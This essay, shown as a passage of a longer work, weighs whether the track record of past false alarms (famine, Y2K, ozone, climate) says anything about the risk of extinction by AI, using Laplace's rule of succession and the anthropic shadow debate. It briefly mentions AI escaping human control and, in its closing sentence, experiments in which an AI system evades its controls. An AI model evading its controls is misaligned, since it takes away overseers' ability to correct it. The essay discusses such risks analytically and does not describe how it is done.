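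Pinker puts extinction by AI in the same class as Y2K for reasons that concern AI itself. He thinks people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which evolution gave humans but designers need not give machines. He also doubts that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

Events in 2026 have made it easier to believe that engineers could be careless. In September, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese news report. He takes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, but thinks careful safety engineering will do more to address them than talk of doom. Two months later, he was still defending his scepticism about extinction.

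Despite its headline, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, by the American writer Michael Lind (2026), is also mostly about AI rather than Covid. Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers, and that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. This approach could work well for most AI products, but it does not settle whether people could lose control of a very capable system. Covid is also a strange example of a false alarm, since it killed many millions of people, though critics of the response may mean that governments overreacted.

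### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded in 2024 to a comparison between fear of AI and old fears of coffee. He argued that one failed warning shows only that some warnings fail, which everybody already knew. People have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To use past panics as a general guide, a sceptic must show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander doubted that anyone had shown this or could.

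Hansen and Tickner studied 88 alleged false alarms, but they took most of their cases from critics of regulation rather than from a list of all warnings, so their study does not show how often warnings turn out to be false.

Alexander also asked how people choose their examples. Anyone who looks for a failed warning will find one, so the example tells the reader almost nothing. A warning picked at random would be slightly better evidence. *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH*, an article in Reason magazine, lists the odds Russell gave in 1963, Ehrlich's predictions of famine and Ripley's forecast of mass extinction. It also lists a 2002 prediction by the geologist Colin Campbell that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. The magazine calls these failed prophecies, but readers can't tell from a list of failures how often prophecies fail.

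People who worry about AI make the same mistake, as Alexander admitted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of releasing useful energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superintelligence is possible.

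Two years later, Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) quoted statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker doubted that AI would improve much. In 2023, for example, Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander chose these examples to win an argument, and they concern what AI can do rather than whether it will kill anyone. But they weaken any case for safety that depends on slow progress.

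In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". The quoted passage doesn't list these forecasts, and the ones that others have scored, such as those in *AI 2027*, have a mixed record.

### Mocked fears that came partly true

Some often-mocked fears were also more accurate than people suppose. *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), by the blogger algon33, reviews several of them, including the fear of coffee. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people used them to spread sedition. Political organising in coffee houses later contributed to the revolution of 1688, which deposed his brother, and to the French Revolution.

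Textile workers who feared machines were right too. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s. Algon33 thinks the benefits of looms, books and coffee houses far outweighed the harm, and concedes that many of the predicted dangers never appeared. The essay's claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works is much weaker, because the essay gives no data for it.

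The scale of the claims could explain these examples. The weavers were right that they would lose their work, but a prediction that nobody would have work would have been wrong. Lewis similarly writes of automation that some jobs disappear and more appear. People who mock the weavers are usually thinking of the larger claim.

### How the count depends on the labels

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for predicting the next case from a short record. If *s* of *n* past warnings proved right, the next one has a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of proving right. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that, before any of them were seen, every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. It never gives a probability of zero, however many warnings have failed.

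If a warning counts as right only when the disaster happened on the predicted scale, the five warnings about 1970s famines, Y2K, ozone loss, global warming and nuclear war all failed, and the next has a 14% chance of being right. That estimate changes greatly if a warning counts as right when the danger behind it was real.

| How one labels the five warnings | Right | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
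| None was right, because no disaster on the predicted scale happened | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Ozone was right, because CFCs did destroy it | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Global warming was right too, because the planet warmed about as projected | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Nuclear war was also a real danger, although it has not happened | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Only famine and Y2K count, because people averted ozone loss and the other two remain open | 0 of 2 | 25% |

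A reasonable person could defend any of these rows. Pinker's judgements about the five match the row that gives 57%, but he never uses the rule and would not accept that figure for AI.

Partisans disagree about whether climate change is a failed prediction. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, an article in the combative political newsletter The Dossier, treats climate change as a failed prophecy and AI as its replacement. It quotes the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and presents him as someone raising another false alarm. But McKibben had given climate change as his reason for taking AI seriously, citing "our failure to heed the early warnings".

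Philosophers call a set of past cases a reference class, and the share that proved true its base rate. Two careful studies of the same subject can give very different base rates. None of the 48 predictions of climate catastrophe whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 came true, so the rule of succession gives the next one a 2% chance. Of 17 early projections of global temperature, 14 were consistent with observations once the researchers corrected for emissions, which gives the next projection a 79% chance of being consistent too. The warning of extinction by AI is more like the catastrophe predictions than the temperature projections, because no tested model connects the measured progress of AI with the death of everyone. But the sample of 48 over-represented famous failures, so 2% is probably too low even for climate catastrophes.

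A list can also be too mixed to be useful. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* names nine technologies that frightened people, from writing and the bicycle to video games. If all nine fears were false, the rule gives the next one a 9% chance of being true, close to Hubinger's minimum of 10% for extinction. This supports neither side, because the 9% only reflects how short the list is. Fears about bicycles damaging people's faces have little to do with whether AI could escape human control.

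A deeper problem with counting warnings is that a warning and a danger are different things. After 98 failures, the rule gives the next warning a 1% chance of coming true, even if all 98 came from one prophet who kept changing the date. If people produce too many warnings, as Pinker and Lewis think, a long list of failures may be better evidence about the people who issue warnings than about the dangers they name.

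### Only survivors can count

No list of past extinction warnings can include one that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list (the survivorship effect).

The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because the disasters in it would have left no observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this shadow makes people underestimate the risk of rare natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

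Their example can be restated with 1,000 planets like Earth. Each has a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption during a certain million years, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving it. About 500 planets have the eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with inhabitants who can study the past, and only 50 of these planets, or 9%, had an eruption. The real chance, 50%, was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabitants would ever find one in their planet's past. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe them out.

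Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that long survival is evidence that such events are rare. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods of a million years each and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

Life is about 280 times as likely to last through all 11 periods if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11 as it is if the chance is 50%. Given that life did last, a record with just one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 50%, because life on such a planet usually survives only if it is lucky enough to have few eruptions. Overall, the evidence favours one in 11 by about 70 to one (280 divided by four), which is what the inhabitants would have concluded from simply counting eruptions. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues paid too much attention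 to the luck and too little to the fact that life survived.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow often compare our evidence about the past to the catch from a fishing net with six-inch holes, which cannot show whether the pond has small fish. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are large. If the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, while humans could not, but Thomas argues that both have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate of the risk.

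The dispute is not quite settled, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* analyzes the Cold War using the common assumption that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. Under that assumption, someone who first thought it equally likely that humanity's chance of surviving the Cold War was 1% or 90% should now give the 1% figure a probability of only 1.1%. *Against Anthropic Shadow* could make the original argument work only by assuming a very large number of inhabited planets and a very specific choice of who counts as an observer. Even Alexey Turchin, who defends anthropic shadow and thinks it may apply to nuclear war, finds that it does "not very large" damage to estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable.

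### What survival cannot show

Thomas has the stronger argument about volcanoes, but his reply is much less useful for AI. Survival is evidence only about dangers that people have lived through. Humans have lived with volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years and with nuclear weapons since 1945. They have not yet lived with superintelligence, so their survival is hardly any evidence about what it would do. Ćirković and colleagues likewise think that deep history seldom helps much in estimating man-made dangers.

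Survival is also weak evidence for distinguishing between small risks, as the calculation with Russell's odds showed. But a government might reasonably spend far more to prevent a 1% risk than a 0.1% one.

The record of smaller catastrophes is nearly free of these problems. If famine had killed 200 million people in the 1970s, more than 3 billion others would have been alive to record it. Ehrlich's failed prediction therefore counts fully against him, just as the mass death in the Second World War counts fully in favour of those who expected it. Researchers could build a fair record of such warnings by choosing their sources and rules before checking which warnings came true. The share that came true would be a good starting point for estimating the chance that AI will kill millions of people, but it would be too high for extinction, which is a much larger claim.

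### Using a track record

A base rate is only a starting point. Suppose one person starts at 2%, the figure from the climate catastrophes, and another at 43%. If both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a warning is true as if it is false, they should move to 17% and 88%, which is still a serious disagreement. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely, they should move to 95% and more than 99%, and their starting points hardly matter. Measurements like those that linked the ozone hole to chlorine can be that strong.

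The evidence about extinction by AI is much weaker, so the answer depends heavily on the choice of reference class. This may be why people argue about Ehrlich so often. They cannot settle the question by examining an AI that does not exist yet, but they can compare warnings about it with his warnings from 1968.

The older cases are more useful for showing which kinds of argument go wrong. Ehrlich extended a trend without accounting for how farmers and parents would respond. Ulrich was right about the soil but gave a date by which whole forests would die. The warnings about ozone and global temperature did better because scientists had measured the cause and could test their calculations. Readers can therefore reasonably discount a forecast that extends a graph of AI progress to a particular year and concludes that everyone will die then. But Ehrlich's mistakes are no reason to discount an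 experiment in which an AI system evades its controls, because other researchers can repeat the experiment.
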